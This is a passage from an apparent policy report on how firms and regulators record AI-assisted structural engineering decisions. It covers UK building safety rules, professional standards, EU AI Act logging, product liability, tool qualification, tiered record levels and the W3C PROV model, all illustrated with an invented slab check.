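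The rules help less if the designers thinned the slab before gateway 2, because change control would not have begun and the log would have no entry for the change. The principal designer must give the client the designs produced before the application, which arguably includes the superseded drawing, but nobody has to explain why it was replaced. The regulator can refuse an application that shows a breach of building regulations or lacks the detail needed to judge compliance. Its reviewers might spot the missing steel, but the regulations do not require them to repeat the check on every column.

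In either case, the AI assistant would not appear in the record. The log must list each person whose advice the team sought, with their occupation, and an AI system is not a person. No rule specifically requires a record of the prompt, the reply, the model version or the approval screen. The client must keep the evidence "recorded" to show compliance, so a reply might qualify, but only if someone saved it. The rules also don't require a record of whether the engineer compared the depth with the current drawing or how long the check took.

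This gap could mislead an investigator. If the record shows only an engineer's name beside the advice, the investigator would probably conclude that the engineer misread a drawing. The firm might then retrain the engineer but leave the old revision in the folder where the assistant found it, and it would have no reason to recheck the assistant's other work.

If someone caught the mistake during construction, another duty might apply. The principal designer and principal contractor must report a design error to the regulator if, once built, it would be likely to put a significant number of people at risk of death or serious injury. They must notify the regulator without undue delay and send a written report within 10 days. What they report is mostly inadmissible against them in criminal proceedings, with exceptions for offences such as giving the regulator false information. An employer cannot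 offer its staff this kind of protection on its own. But the report has to describe only the error, the risk and the remedy. It does not have to give the cause, so it too could omit the assistant's role.

As of early December 2026, neither the Building Safety Regulator nor the government appears to have published anything on the use of AI in gateway applications or golden thread records. Professional bodies have started to take positions, including the building services engineers' institution, as Traviss (2026) reports in *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*. The lack of official guidance matters because an AI assistant could also draft the explanation of how a changed slab still complies, and the log would look the same as if an engineer had written it.

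### How well the regime is working

NFRC's *Navigating Gateway Two* (2026) puts the approval rate for gateway 2 applications at 32% between early November 2025 and late January 2026, across 698 decisions. Poor information was a large part of why new-build applications failed. The Building Safety Regulator's Innovation Unit, which handles these applications, made 39 decisions in that period. It ruled 56% of the applications invalid, rejected 18% and approved 13%. The regulator describes invalid applications as those "lacking basic detail".

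Approval rates have since risen sharply, with the latest figures in the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) showing 92% approval across 403 decisions in the 12 weeks to 1 November. This rate is not comparable with the winter ones because the regulator now leaves invalid applications out of its calculation, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *BSR update shows 108 new build decisions over 12 weeks* (2026). The same change would raise the Innovation Unit's winter approval rate from 13% to about 29% without any improvement in the applications.

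That change in counting explains only part of the rise. Applicants have probably learned what the regulator expects, and the regulator has published more guidance and worked more closely with them. The approval rate therefore can't show how much of the rise is due to better records and how much to this extra help.

The median approval time for new buildings also fell, from 43 weeks to 22 in the year to August, according to Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026). The legal limit is 12 weeks unless the applicant agrees to more. Applicants' documents are only one cause of delay. In its figures to late June, the Building Safety Regulator reported 1,505 applications in progress and was still recruiting staff to shorten decision times. By 5 October there were 1,706, according to BCIS's *Latest building control approval application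 data* (2026), partly because applicants had hurried to apply before a new levy.

Gateway 3 is a harder test of record-keeping than gateway 2, which mostly tests whether a team can describe a building it has not yet built. At gateway 3, the client must show that the finished building matches the approved design and that the log covers every change. So far only work on existing buildings has reached this stage. By the end of June the regulator had decided 124 such applications and approved 86% of them, with a median time of 16 weeks. Inside Housing's *How building safety managers can navigate Gateway 3 smoothly* reports that more recent approvals have been slower, averaging 20 weeks against a legal limit of eight. The regulator expects the first application for a new building in April 2027. Until then, nobody can say whether a golden thread that began with the first drawings will reach a building's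 owner in a usable state.

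## What other laws and professional rules require

English building law has no rules specific to AI, but a firm that uses AI may also have to follow the rules of a professional body, a product regulator or the EU. Surveyors now have to record why they trusted an AI output. Structural engineers have general duties of competence and review but few rules about records. The EU's logging rules probably do not apply to a tool used only for design.

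### The surveyors' standard

*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out the rules that RICS has applied to its members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. Structural engineers outside RICS do not have to follow these rules, but they are worth reading closely because they require a written judgement on particular AI outputs. RICS takes its standards into account in disciplinary cases and expects courts to do the same.

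The standard covers only outputs with a material impact on the surveying service, which depends on whether and how the output can influence the work. A summary that a surveyor relies on when writing a report would normally count, as would a recommendation about which part of a building to inspect for a fault. A firm that decides its use of AI is material must record that decision and the reasons. It does not have to record a decision that its use is not material, so there may be no record of the judgement that took a tool outside the rules.

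Before using a system that these rules cover, the firm must assess in writing whether AI is the best tool for the task, although a standing policy can meet this requirement. It must keep a register of its AI systems that gives each one's purpose, date of first use and next review date. It must also ask suppliers in writing about matters such as their training data and liability, and record how far the system has been tested. Anything a supplier will not disclose goes into a risk register, which the firm must review at least every quarter. The system register does not have to give the model version, which is a serious omission because a supplier can replace the model without changing the product name.

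The most useful requirement for an investigator is the written decision on reliability. It must state the assumptions, each main concern, the reason for it and whether anything could lessen it, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. A named, qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise the decision and accept responsibility for using the output. According to RICS, this duty applies to individual members as well as firms, while the register requirement applies only to firms.

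If the engineer in the invented example assumed that the 360 mm depth came from the current drawing, following this standard would have meant stating that assumption in the decision. Writing it down might have led the engineer to check the drawing. Even if it hadn't, an investigator would know what the engineer believed.

However, the firm might never have written such a decision for this column. Where AI produces outputs in high volume, the standard asks only for random "dip samples" at regular intervals. Say the invented tower has 400 column checks, 10 of them based on the superseded drawing, and the firm samples 20. The chance of picking at least one bad check is

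1 − C(390, 20) / C(400, 20) ≈ 40%

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If only one check is bad, the chance falls to 5%. The standard sets no sample size. Whoever examines the sample must also compare the depth with the drawing, or picking the right column achieves nothing.

Before the firm uses such a system, it must tell clients in writing when and why it will do so. The terms of engagement must explain how a client can contest the use of AI, seek redress or opt out, if opting out is possible. They must also describe the firm's insurance cover for AI if that information is available. On request, the firm must supply its decisions on reliability. The standard sets no retention period for any of these records, so if a client asks five years later, the firm may have deleted them.

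### Engineers and responsible charge

The Institution of Structural Engineers asks for records at the level of the firm. Its guidance recommends that firms share an AI policy with clients and other designers, document risk assessments, and give staff a way to report concerns, anonymously if necessary. It suggests that a senior engineer review any design an AI system produces. It also recommends that when someone reports an unsafe tool, the firm be able to track the projects where related errors may have gone unnoticed, which would have helped with the invented slab. The firm would need to know which projects used the tool, but the guidance does not recommend recording each AI-assisted decision.

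In North America, the corresponding idea is responsible charge. A licensed engineer who seals a design must have directed and controlled the work behind it. The National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, holds in its position statement that reviewing documents after others have prepared them, without any part in developing the design, does not amount to responsible charge. In Case 24-02, a hypothetical, the society's ethics board found that an engineer who gave AI-drafted plans only a superficial review had not kept responsible charge.

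Responsible charge is a stricter test than the one many firms apply to AI, which is whether a person looked at the output. The engineer in the invented example approved a finished check, but whether that engineer was in responsible charge depends on who made the earlier choices, such as selecting the inputs and setting the method. A seal on a drawing does not show who made those choices.

### An American warning letter

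Rules about approval can apply to unreviewed AI work even if they don't mention AI. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration, followed an inspection of a small Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs. The firm had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. The agency treated the firm's failure to review these documents as a breach of 21 CFR 211.22(c), an ordinary manufacturing rule that makes a drug firm's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting such documents.

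The inspectors also found that the firm had not done process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably yields a sound product. The firm replied that it did not know this was a legal requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. To find that omission, someone had to compare the agent's documents with the law, not just proofread them, much as someone at Renton had to compare the removal records with the aircraft.

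If the firm resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output it uses for this work. The letter does not require the firm to mark which documents AI wrote. The agency's account of the AI use relies on what the firm told inspectors, who might otherwise have taken the documents for ordinary procedures.

An FDA warning letter about herpes products was the agency's fourth to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). Manufacturing Chemist reports that it may be the first to name misuse of AI as a manufacturing deficiency. The case is extreme, because inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes. It is therefore a weak guide to how regulators would treat a competent firm with a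 patchy review process.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its main record-keeping duties on high-risk systems, a legal category covered below. Article 12, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

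The article leaves most of the records' content unspecified. It lists minimum entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. No such list exists for engineering. For the hypothetical slab, a similar list would include the drawing the assistant read and the engineer who checked it.

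Articles 19 and 26 require the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The deployer, which uses the system in its work, must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Other laws can require longer. A building's design can take more than six months to reach the site, so a firm that kept logs only for the minimum period could delete the log of a column check before the contractor pours the concrete. Six months may be reasonable for software that makes thousands of decisions a day and whose faults appear quickly.

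None of this applies yet. The amendments described in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the three articles without changing their wording. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for systems tied to the regulated products in Annex I. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it later. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

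### Is a design tool high-risk?

The invented tower is in England, outside the EU. If an identical tower stood in Dublin, an AI system that decides whether a floor needs more steel would very probably not count as high-risk under EU law, though an engineer might expect it to.

Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. It is also high-risk, with some exceptions, if it has a use listed in Annex III. Annex I covers lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices, among other things, but not buildings or construction products. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive. They also treat an AI system as a safety component only if it is, or is intended to be,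 part of the regulated product.

The draft gives the example of an AI system that times lift doors and detects obstacles, which may be a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone. By contrast, an AI assistant that an engineer used to size the steel frame of a lift in the Dublin tower would never become part of the lift, even though its mistake could kill more people than a badly timed door.

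The July amendments make the position a little less certain. They exclude systems used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as convenience or automation, but they count any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component. Read literally, that includes a design assistant. The argument still fails for the floor slab, because Article 6 also requires a product on the Annex I list, but it is stronger for the lift frame. However, the amended definition still describes a safety component as part of a product or of another AI system, and a tool that stays in the design office is part of neither. The guidelines date from May, before the amendments, and the Commission does not appear to have issued a final version.

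The provider's description of the system matters too. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendments, lets the provider determine whether a system is intended to reduce safety risks. A supplier of a general assistant has little reason to market it for punching shear checks.

Annex III covers critical infrastructure, but not its design. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft requires the system to be a safety component in managing and operating the infrastructure, and its user to be an organisation that the state has designated as critical. One example is a system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges to help prevent collapse. Logging duties can therefore apply to an AI system that monitors a weak bridge but not to the one used to design it.

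The amendments removed most of the Act's direct duties for AI in machines, but the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Article 19, so machinery law will probably require providers to retain logs.

### What product liability adds

The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives some firms a reason to keep records that no regulator requires. It lets injured people claim compensation for defective products without proving that the maker was careless, and it expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products generally stay under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software.

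A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks a legally required logging function. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

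In the Dublin version of the invented example, an injured resident could bring such a claim against the assistant's supplier. The engineering firm sells a service, so it would more likely face a claim in negligence or contract. The supplier might answer that its software read the file it received and that the firm had supplied the wrong one, but it would need the log to prove this.

The directive does not require anyone to create records, and defendants have to disclose only evidence they have. Logging little and deleting early is still risky for a supplier, because a court might treat a suspicious gap as a failure to disclose, and a supplier with no records would struggle to rebut a presumption made on other grounds. Claims can generally begin up to 10 years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A supplier that deletes its logs after six months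 may comply with the AI Act but have no defence for most of that time.

### Proving that a tool can be trusted

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with electronic and software systems people depend on for protection, such as a car's brakes. Its standards use an established method, called tool qualification, to decide how much evidence a design tool needs. They require more evidence when a tool's errors could do more harm without anyone noticing.

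ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, bases its assessment of a tool on whether the tool's errors could end up in the product or hide an error already there, and on how likely other steps are to prevent or catch such an error.

| Could a tool error affect the product? | Confidence that other steps would prevent or catch it | Tool confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| No | Any | 1 |
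| Yes | High | 1 |
| Yes | Medium | 2 |
| Yes | Low | 3 |

A tool at level 1 needs no qualification. At levels 2 and 3, engineers must supply evidence, such as a history of successful use, an assessment of how the supplier developed the tool, or validation tests. The standard recommends more demanding methods as the potential harm rises.

DO-330, used in aviation, has five levels of tool qualification. The strictest applies to a tool that could insert an error into software whose failure could destroy an aircraft. A tool that could only miss an existing error gets one of the two lowest levels. A tool needs qualification only when it replaces or reduces some other step and nobody verifies its output. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, similarly puts text editors, test tools and compilers, which turn source code into a running program, in three separate classes.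 Engineers need evidence that a compiler conforms to its specification.

The reasoning in these standards also applies to concrete slabs, although the standards do not cover them. The assistant in the invented example would be at level 3 because it could put an error into the building, and an engineer who approves a one-line result is unlikely to catch it. If a simple program compared every depth with the current drawing and conventional software repeated the calculation, the assistant might drop to level 1, and the firm would need evidence about those two programs instead.

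Language models are poor candidates for qualification. Validation compares a tool with its specification, and nobody can specify the right answer to every prompt an engineer might write. Good results on test problems are weak evidence about the next problem, as Yang and Wang found when they changed a single value or assumption. Qualification also applies to a particular version in a particular setup, and suppliers often change their online models. A firm can make testing more meaningful by fixing the version or running a model on its own computers, but it still lacks a specification to test against. The supplier holds most of the evidence about how the model was developed.

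Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, surveyed AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. They found the same gaps in all four, including the lack of a standard way to evaluate trustworthiness and little use of formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its requirements). They proposed a shared scheme modelled on the graded certification used in aviation and cars. Until such a scheme exists, a firm that relies on an unqualified model has to show that something else checked the output.

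### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must record | How long | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RICS standard on AI | RICS members and regulated firms | Why AI use is material, the systems, their risks, decisions on reliability | Not stated | Uses judged immaterial, model versions, most individual outputs in high-volume work |
| Institution of Structural Engineers guidance | Advice for structural engineers | AI policy, risk assessments, roles and resources | Not stated | Individual AI-assisted decisions |
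| Responsible charge | Licensed engineers in North America | The engineer's seal and signature | Depends on the state or province | How far the engineer directed the work, and what AI contributed |
| FDA manufacturing rules | Makers of drugs sold in the US | Approved procedures and specifications, production records | For batch records, generally at least a year past the expiry date | Whether AI wrote a document |
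| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Automatic event logs | At least six months | Very probably, any tool used only for design |
| Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | Nothing directly, but courts can order disclosure | Claims possible for 10 years, sometimes 25 | A duty to create records |
| Tool qualification standards | Developers of safety-related electronics and software who work to them | The tool's version, its classification and the evidence for trusting it | Depends on the standard and the project | An accepted method for language models |

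## Which decisions to record, and at what cost

These rules do little to help a firm choose which decisions to explain in writing. A firm that demands an explanation for every decision will spend heavily and probably get poor explanations. If it leaves the choice to each engineer, it will miss decisions that seemed routine, such as the slab check in the invented example. It is more workable to have software log every AI-assisted decision, and to ask people to write explanations only where an error could do serious harm and little else is likely to stop it.

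### Three questions

A firm can sort its decisions by how bad an undetected error would be, how much each decision relied on AI, and whether a later check would catch the error.

An error is serious if it could injure someone or force the owner to repair the structure, even if it is unlikely. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), non-binding guidance for medical device makers, recommends considering any reasonably foreseeable software failure, such as one caused by a power cut.

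Reliance is low if someone reached the same result without the assistant, for example by a hand calculation from the current drawing. It is high if the engineer only read the assistant's answer and found it plausible.

The FDA guidance illustrates the value of a later check with two versions of software that orders materials and delivers them to the production line. The agency does not class the software as high-risk if a qualified person checks the materials before use, but it does if the software makes that check too.

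Engineers should count a later check only if they can name it and confirm that it covers the possible error. FIGG could have named the peer review of its bridge in Miami, but the reviewer had not analysed the joint that failed.

### Three recording levels

The software keeps an event log in every case. The lowest level is this log alone, which takes none of the engineer's time. At the middle level, the engineer adds a few lines giving the main assumption and the reason for accepting the result, which takes about five minutes. A full record answers all ten of an investigator's questions and takes perhaps 40 minutes.

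The event log is enough unless an error could be serious. In that case, the decision moves up one level if it relies heavily on AI, and one level if no later check would catch the error. All the decisions in this table are invented.

| Invented decision | Could an error be serious? | Reliance on AI | Would a later check catch it? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating how much concrete to budget for | No, it would only cost money | High | Perhaps | Event log only |
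| Choosing a steel beam for the roof | Yes | High | Yes, separate software checks every beam | Short note |
| Checking the slab at one column | Yes | High | No | Full record |

The slab gets a full record because the engineer accepted the depth without comparing it with the current drawing, the regulator does not have to repeat the calculation, and the concrete would hide the missing steel from an inspector.

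A short note is enough for the beam only if the checking software and the assistant take their data from different sources. CROSS (2026), a confidential reporting scheme for structural and fire safety, describes a case in which a design program's database contained wrong data for a steel section. If the assistant had taken its figures from that database, a later check with the same program would have repeated the mistake.

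Writing a full record for each of the invented tower's 400 column checks would take 267 hours. One full record can cover the whole batch if the engineer used the same method and sources throughout, with a separate record for any column that differs. If automatic checks covered every depth and calculation, the batch would need only a short note.

The firm should assign these levels to types of decision before the work starts. The engineer in the example thought the slab check was routine and, if asked at the time, would probably have chosen the lowest level.

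### Changes, overrides and departures from the code

A decision should move up one level if it changes approved work, overrides a result or departs from the design code.

A change can invalidate an earlier check that nobody has touched. In the invented example, 360 mm was the right depth until someone thinned the floor. Late changes can also escape the review that the original design received, as the retightening of the steel rods in Miami did. If the change control log already contains the reasons, the engineer's note can cite the entry instead of repeating it.

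An override leaves two conflicting results, and a later reader needs to know why the engineer preferred one. The engineer may have rejected the assistant's answer, or accepted it despite a software warning or a conflicting hand calculation. In Miami, FIGG recorded no reason for preferring its lower estimate of the sliding force.

If a design follows the code, another engineer can look up the clause that justifies it, but only the designer can give the reason for a departure from the code.

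### Where structural errors arise

Past errors can help a firm decide which types of decision belong at each level. In the review that Lockhart describes, 43% of structural safety reports involved digital processes. Calculation errors accounted for 22% of all reports, errors in digital building models and other modelling for 13%, and incorrect use of monitoring methods for 8%. The calculation errors were often linked to inconsistent calculations and assumptions, which is a good reason to include the main assumption in every short note.

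These percentages are based on problems that people chose to report, so they are useful for deciding where to look but not for estimating how often a given type of decision goes wrong.

Livesey (2025), in *What we're learning from CROSS*, describes a real slab whose design would have warranted a full record. The walls on two floors of a house did not line up, so the concrete slab between them had to carry the upper walls. The designers modelled these masonry walls as slim concrete ones, and the software treated them as stiff beams. As a result, the slab was given less than half the reinforcement it needed. It cracked and required significant strengthening. Nobody had done a basic hand calculation or independently reviewed the model.

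The published accounts differ on why the designers modelled the walls this way. Livesey says they did it to save time, while Building Engineer's *Cross Report* calls it a mistake. A short note from the time might have settled the question. Having to write "I have modelled the block walls as concrete" might also have made the engineer reconsider.

### The cost in hours and storage

Suppose an invented firm makes 2,000 AI-assisted decisions a year. The table compares a full record for every decision with the three-level approach.

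| Invented firm | Decisions | Minutes each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full record every time** | 2,000 | 40 | 1,333 |
| Event log only | 1,700 | 0 | 0 |
| Short note | 250 | 5 | 21 |
| Full record | 50 | 40 | 33 |
| **Three levels together** | 2,000 | | 54 |

Full records for everything would take up about four-fifths of one engineer's working year. The three levels would take about seven working days.

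The time saved depends on how many decisions reach the top level. If another 100 of the logged decisions needed full records, the total would rise from 54 hours to 121. Spending half a minute sorting each decision would add 17 hours, which is another reason to assign levels by type.

Storage is cheap by comparison. Suppose each decision involves an average of 220 interactions, counting each prompt, each reply and each time an agent uses other software. The firm then stores 440,000 interactions a year. At 0.2 MB each, that is 88 GB, which would fit on an ordinary phone. The total would be much larger if the log included copies of building models or screen recordings. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues) cites mobile apps that generated gigabytes of audit data in minutes.

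Good measurements of the time engineers spend on records seem to be scarce, and official estimates rely heavily on consultants' judgement. The Welsh Government's *Building Safety Act 2022 Phase 2* (2025), a cost assessment for similar rules in Wales, estimates that the golden thread would cost £0.44 million over ten years, about 5% of the £8.93 million cost of the rules for higher-risk buildings. For each new building, the golden thread estimate allows three days to write a procedure, half an hour's training for each of three people, and £21,000 for a software licence. It doesn't include the hours people would spend adding information during the project.

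The same assessment assumes that the principal designer of a small block of flats outside the stricter regime would need ten extra days to gather evidence that the work complies with building regulations.

### Why designers rarely write down their reasons

The 54 hours will be worthwhile only if people write useful notes, and past attempts to record designers' reasoning are discouraging. In 1970, Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed the issue-based information system, or IBIS, which divides a design discussion into issues, positions on each issue, and arguments for or against them. For the invented slab, the issue would be whether the column needs shear reinforcement. One position would be "no". The assistant's calculation would be an argument for it, and the fact that nobody had confirmed the depth would be an argument against it.

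Starting in the 1980s, researchers built software for IBIS and related methods, and some trials went well. In one, a project team at NCR, a computer maker, used a plain-text version. Jeff Conklin and KC Burgess Yakemovic, who reported on the trial, estimated that catching design errors early saved several times what the method cost. Even so, few firms adopted such systems for everyday work.

One reason was that the systems required designers to sort half-formed thoughts into categories while they were still working on the problem.

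Another was that the people who wrote the entries rarely benefited from them. In 1988 the computer scientist Jonathan Grudin identified this as a common reason why software for groups fails. A shared calendar, for example, helps whoever arranges meetings, but everyone else has to keep it up to date. Design rationale mostly helps people who alter or investigate a structure years later, when the person who wrote the rationale may have left the firm.

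Rolls-Royce was an exception. Its engineers adopted DRed, a simpler IBIS-style editor developed with the University of Cambridge, which they could use to work through their own design problems.

A firm that wants good short notes should therefore make them useful to the engineers who write them. Software can fill in the file names and versions, and engineers can bring the notes to a design review instead of preparing separate slides. An AI assistant could draft the note, but the engineer would still have to confirm that it gave the real reasons for the decision. Otherwise, an investigator might later read a plausible explanation that didn't reflect anyone's actual reasoning.

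### Safety clutter

Research on safety paperwork suggests that too many records can also distract people from the hazards themselves. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish activities meant to manage safety from the actual prevention of injury. They argue that evidence of the activities often takes the place of evidence that people are safe, because safety is so hard to measure. A firm can easily count its completed records, even ones made for show, but the count is little evidence that its slabs will stand up.

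Rae and Provan accept that this work can be useful, because an organisation may need it to convince clients and regulators that it is doing enough, and could not operate without their confidence. But the people doing the work may lose sight of its purpose. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals often could not state an objective for their tasks. A firm can check the purpose of each field in a record template by asking who will read it and what they will do with the answer.

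Researchers use the term "safety clutter" for procedures and paperwork done in the name of safety that do not make the work safer. In *Decluttering Safety*, Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in Australian construction, including contractors, regulators and union officials. One union official described 32-page method statements, which explain how to do a job safely. An employers' representative said firms had added short hazard cards because they knew nobody read the long statements. Boeing's 50-page instruction for removal records seems to have grown similarly.

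In another case, a company fitted its vehicles with trackers but still made drivers fill in a journey form. Engineers would duplicate data in the same way if they had to type a file name that the event log had already captured.

There is stronger evidence that people resent clutter than that it causes harm. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports on a study that links clutter to a plateau in serious injuries and deaths in North American construction, but a plateau can have many causes. Lim and colleagues warn that nobody has tested what happens when firms remove supposed clutter, and that some of it may protect people. The safest items to cut are those that duplicate the log, because the log still holds the information.

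English builders have made similar complaints about the golden thread. King, in *The golden thread is becoming a golden burden*, describes contractors recreating information afterwards and building operators chasing records years after a project ends. He blames unclear expectations and information scattered across many firms and formats. King works for Procore, which sells construction software, so he has an interest in the problem. His account still supports recording a decision when it is made, while the engineer has the drawing open and remembers the reason.

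Staff can see benefits in record-keeping, though some resist it. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. But 23 said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping, and 16% said their organisation had to record things it would prefer not to. The respondents came from many industries and most had no more than five years' experience, so engineers' views may differ.

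### When a fuller record is worth its cost

In principle, a firm should write a fuller record when

*p* × *g* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the decision contains a serious error, *L* is the loss the error would cause, *c* is the cost of the record, and *g* is how much the record increases the chance that someone will find the error in time. The rule leaves out the record's value after a failure, when people may use it to identify other unsafe columns or clear someone of blame, so it somewhat understates the case for writing the record.

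The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an engineer's time costs £90 an hour, so a 40-minute record costs £60, and a slab failure would cost £10 million. If one check in 1,000 contains a serious error, the record pays for itself if it raises the chance of catching the error by at least 0.6 percentage points. For a budget estimate where a mistake would cost £2,000, the record could not pay for itself at that error rate even if it caught every mistake.

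The firm can measure *c* and roughly estimate *L*, but *p* and *g* are unknown. Error reports cannot give *p*, because nobody knows how many sound decisions engineers made over the same period. The effect of a safety measure is just as hard to establish. The Welsh Government assessment values the rework that the new rules would avoid in higher-risk buildings at £1.08 million. It adds £2.89 million on the illustrative assumption that the rules would halve the risk of another defect on the scale of the cladding crisis. These total less than half of the £8.93 million cost, so the case for the rules depends largely on benefits that were not given a monetary value, such as fewer casualties.

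The rule is still useful because *L* varies so widely. The loss from a collapse could be thousands of times the loss from a bad budget estimate, so even crude guesses at *p* and *g* will usually put the two decisions at different levels.

The arithmetic can also be misleading because it treats each record separately. As records pile up, people skim them, and *g* falls for every record. The engineer could also spend the 40 minutes on something better. Comparing the invented slab's depth with the current drawing would take a minute or two and would have exposed the error. Firms should not cut the time for checks to make time for records.

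### The case for logging everything

The main argument against recording only some decisions is that nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. The shortcut in modelling the walls of that house may have seemed trivial at the time. The engineers who used the program with the faulty steel data may never have consciously decided to trust its figures. A log of the program versions and steel sections used on each job would let a firm find the affected beams, even if nobody wrote a note about them.

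The case for keeping records is stronger for AI agents because, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), someone may manipulate the information an agent works from, and that information may no longer exist after an incident. The paper urges organisations to collect as much of it as possible, but describes efficient collection as an open research problem. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default, balancing this against storage costs and privacy, and keep the logs longer where an incident could be more severe.

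These are good reasons to log every decision automatically, but they do not justify asking people to write about every one. The drawback of being selective is that if one of the invented firm's 1,700 logged decisions led to a failure, an investigator would have the event log but no rationale. Compulsory notes might have provided one, although the history of IBIS suggests that many would have contained too little detail to help.

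Complete logs also have drawbacks beyond the cost of storage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) raises privacy concerns about logging users' data, and notes that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after an organisation has disguised it. Chappidi and colleagues note that collecting data widely and narrowing it down later may conflict with the data protection principle of recording only what is needed. In their survey, 47% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. Engineers who expect this may instead use an AI tool that the firm does not log.

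A firm can reduce the risk of having chosen the wrong decisions to record by adding a random sample. Writing a short note on one in 50 of the 1,700 decisions logged each year would produce 34 notes and take under three hours. The notes would also give investigators some ordinary decisions to compare with a failed one. If someone independently rechecked the 34 decisions, the firm would slowly learn how often such decisions go wrong. Finding no errors in the first 34 would still be consistent with an error rate as high as about 8%.

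## What the record should contain

A full record has to contain the answers to all ten of an investigator's questions about a decision such as the invented slab check. To work out which fields the record needs, a firm can draw the decision as a network of documents, steps and people, because an investigator will have to trace the connections between them. A standard notation for such networks already exists.

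### The W3C PROV model

PROV is a standard way of describing where something came from. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published it in 2013. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) builds every description from three elements:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed features. A drawing, a calculation and the concrete slab itself all count.
- An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Running a calculation is an activity.
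- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

Relations connect these elements. *Usage* links an activity to an entity it used, and *generation* links an entity to the activity that produced it. *Derivation* links an entity to an earlier one that influenced it, such as a revised drawing to the original. *Association* links an activity to an agent. *Delegation* links that agent to whoever it acted for, who keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

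Responsibility has a looser meaning in PROV than in law. An AI assistant can be an agent even though it cannot hold a legal duty, so the record should also show which firm it acted for.

In PROV terms, the invented slab decision looks like this:

| Invented activity | What it used | What it generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign, 2 March | Drawing revision B | Drawing revision C, with a thinner slab | Design team |
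| AI run, 9 March | Drawing revision B, the engineer's instruction | Calculation | AI assistant, acting for the engineering firm |
| Review, 10 March | Calculation | Review note | Engineer |
| Approval, 10 March | Calculation, review note | Approved result: no shear reinforcement | Engineer, acting for the firm |
| Detailing, 12 March | Approved result, drawing revision C | Reinforcement drawing | Technician, acting for the firm |

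One link in the record shows that the AI run used drawing revision B when revision C had existed for a week, so the check relied on the wrong drawing. A reader can spot this error without understanding punching shear. A simple program could also find it by listing every activity that used a drawing after a newer revision had come out.

The link works only if the record identifies the revision. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) treats each revision of a document as a new entity. If a firm overwrites each version with the next, the same file name refers to different slab designs at different times.

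Even with the link, someone still has to compare the two drawings, because using revision B would have done no harm if revision C had only moved a doorway. The link also doesn't prove that a file influenced the result. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. If the assistant had opened both revisions, the log would contain two usage links, and an investigator would have to work out which drawing supplied the 360 mm. It is better to record a source for each value than a list of files for the whole run.

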